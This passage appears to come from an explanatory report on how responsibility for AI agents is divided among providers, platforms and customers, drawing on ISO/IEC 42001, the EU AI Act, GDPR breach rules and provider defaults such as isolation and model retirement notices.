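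ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it divides responsibilities with suppliers and customers. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, and Ansari notes that Anthropic publishes a certificate. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for assigning responsibility, but it does not test a sandbox, and two certified companies could still misunderstand each other about a network setting.

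Binding rules leave much of the division of responsibility unsettled. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it gives the developer of such a model extra duties. Ansari points out that this threshold doesn't account for how anyone runs the model afterwards. Giving an agent an administrator's password, for example, doesn't affect whether its model meets the threshold. Ansari also cites an argument that the Act puts duties on developers but largely fails to settle who is accountable for harm once a system is in use.

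The EU's General Data Protection Regulation divides duties more clearly, though only for personal data. A company that decides why and how to use such data may hire only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, and must have a written contract with them. A supplier that learns of a breach must tell the company without undue delay. The company then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the law firm is in the EU, it can't leave all the responsibility to the data company.

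### Provider defaults or customer control

The best argument for making providers responsible is that safe defaults protect people who never change a setting. The same argument applies to a platform team inside a company. A provider can also fix a flaw once for everybody, as Anthropic did with Cowork's session tokens.

But a provider doesn't know what each customer's agent is for, so it can't write rules like the law firm's. Its mistakes also reach as many customers as its fixes do. Strong provider controls can also hinder the customer, as Cowork's virtual machine did when it kept out the customer's security software.

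Customers who want control therefore have good reasons, especially if they hold sensitive data and employ people who can manage a proxy. Many customers have no such staff. A dental practice that buys an agent to book appointments is unlikely to compare tool descriptions at every connection, and its supplier shouldn't expect it to.

It seems fairest to divide responsibility according to what each party knows. Providers and platforms should supply isolation, protected settings files and warnings about changed tools, and enable them by default, because they are useful whatever the agent's task. The customer should decide which data the agent can read, who may receive it and which actions need approval, because those decisions depend on the work. A customer that turns off a default should be responsible for the result. This is fair only if the provider discloses what each service behind an address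 can do and any upcoming changes.

Model changes require work from both the provider and the customer. Ansari reports that OpenAI gives advance notice by email and on a web page before it retires a model, so customers have time to test the replacement with their own tools and permissions. But customers can't count on the provider to keep its testing platform available. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026.
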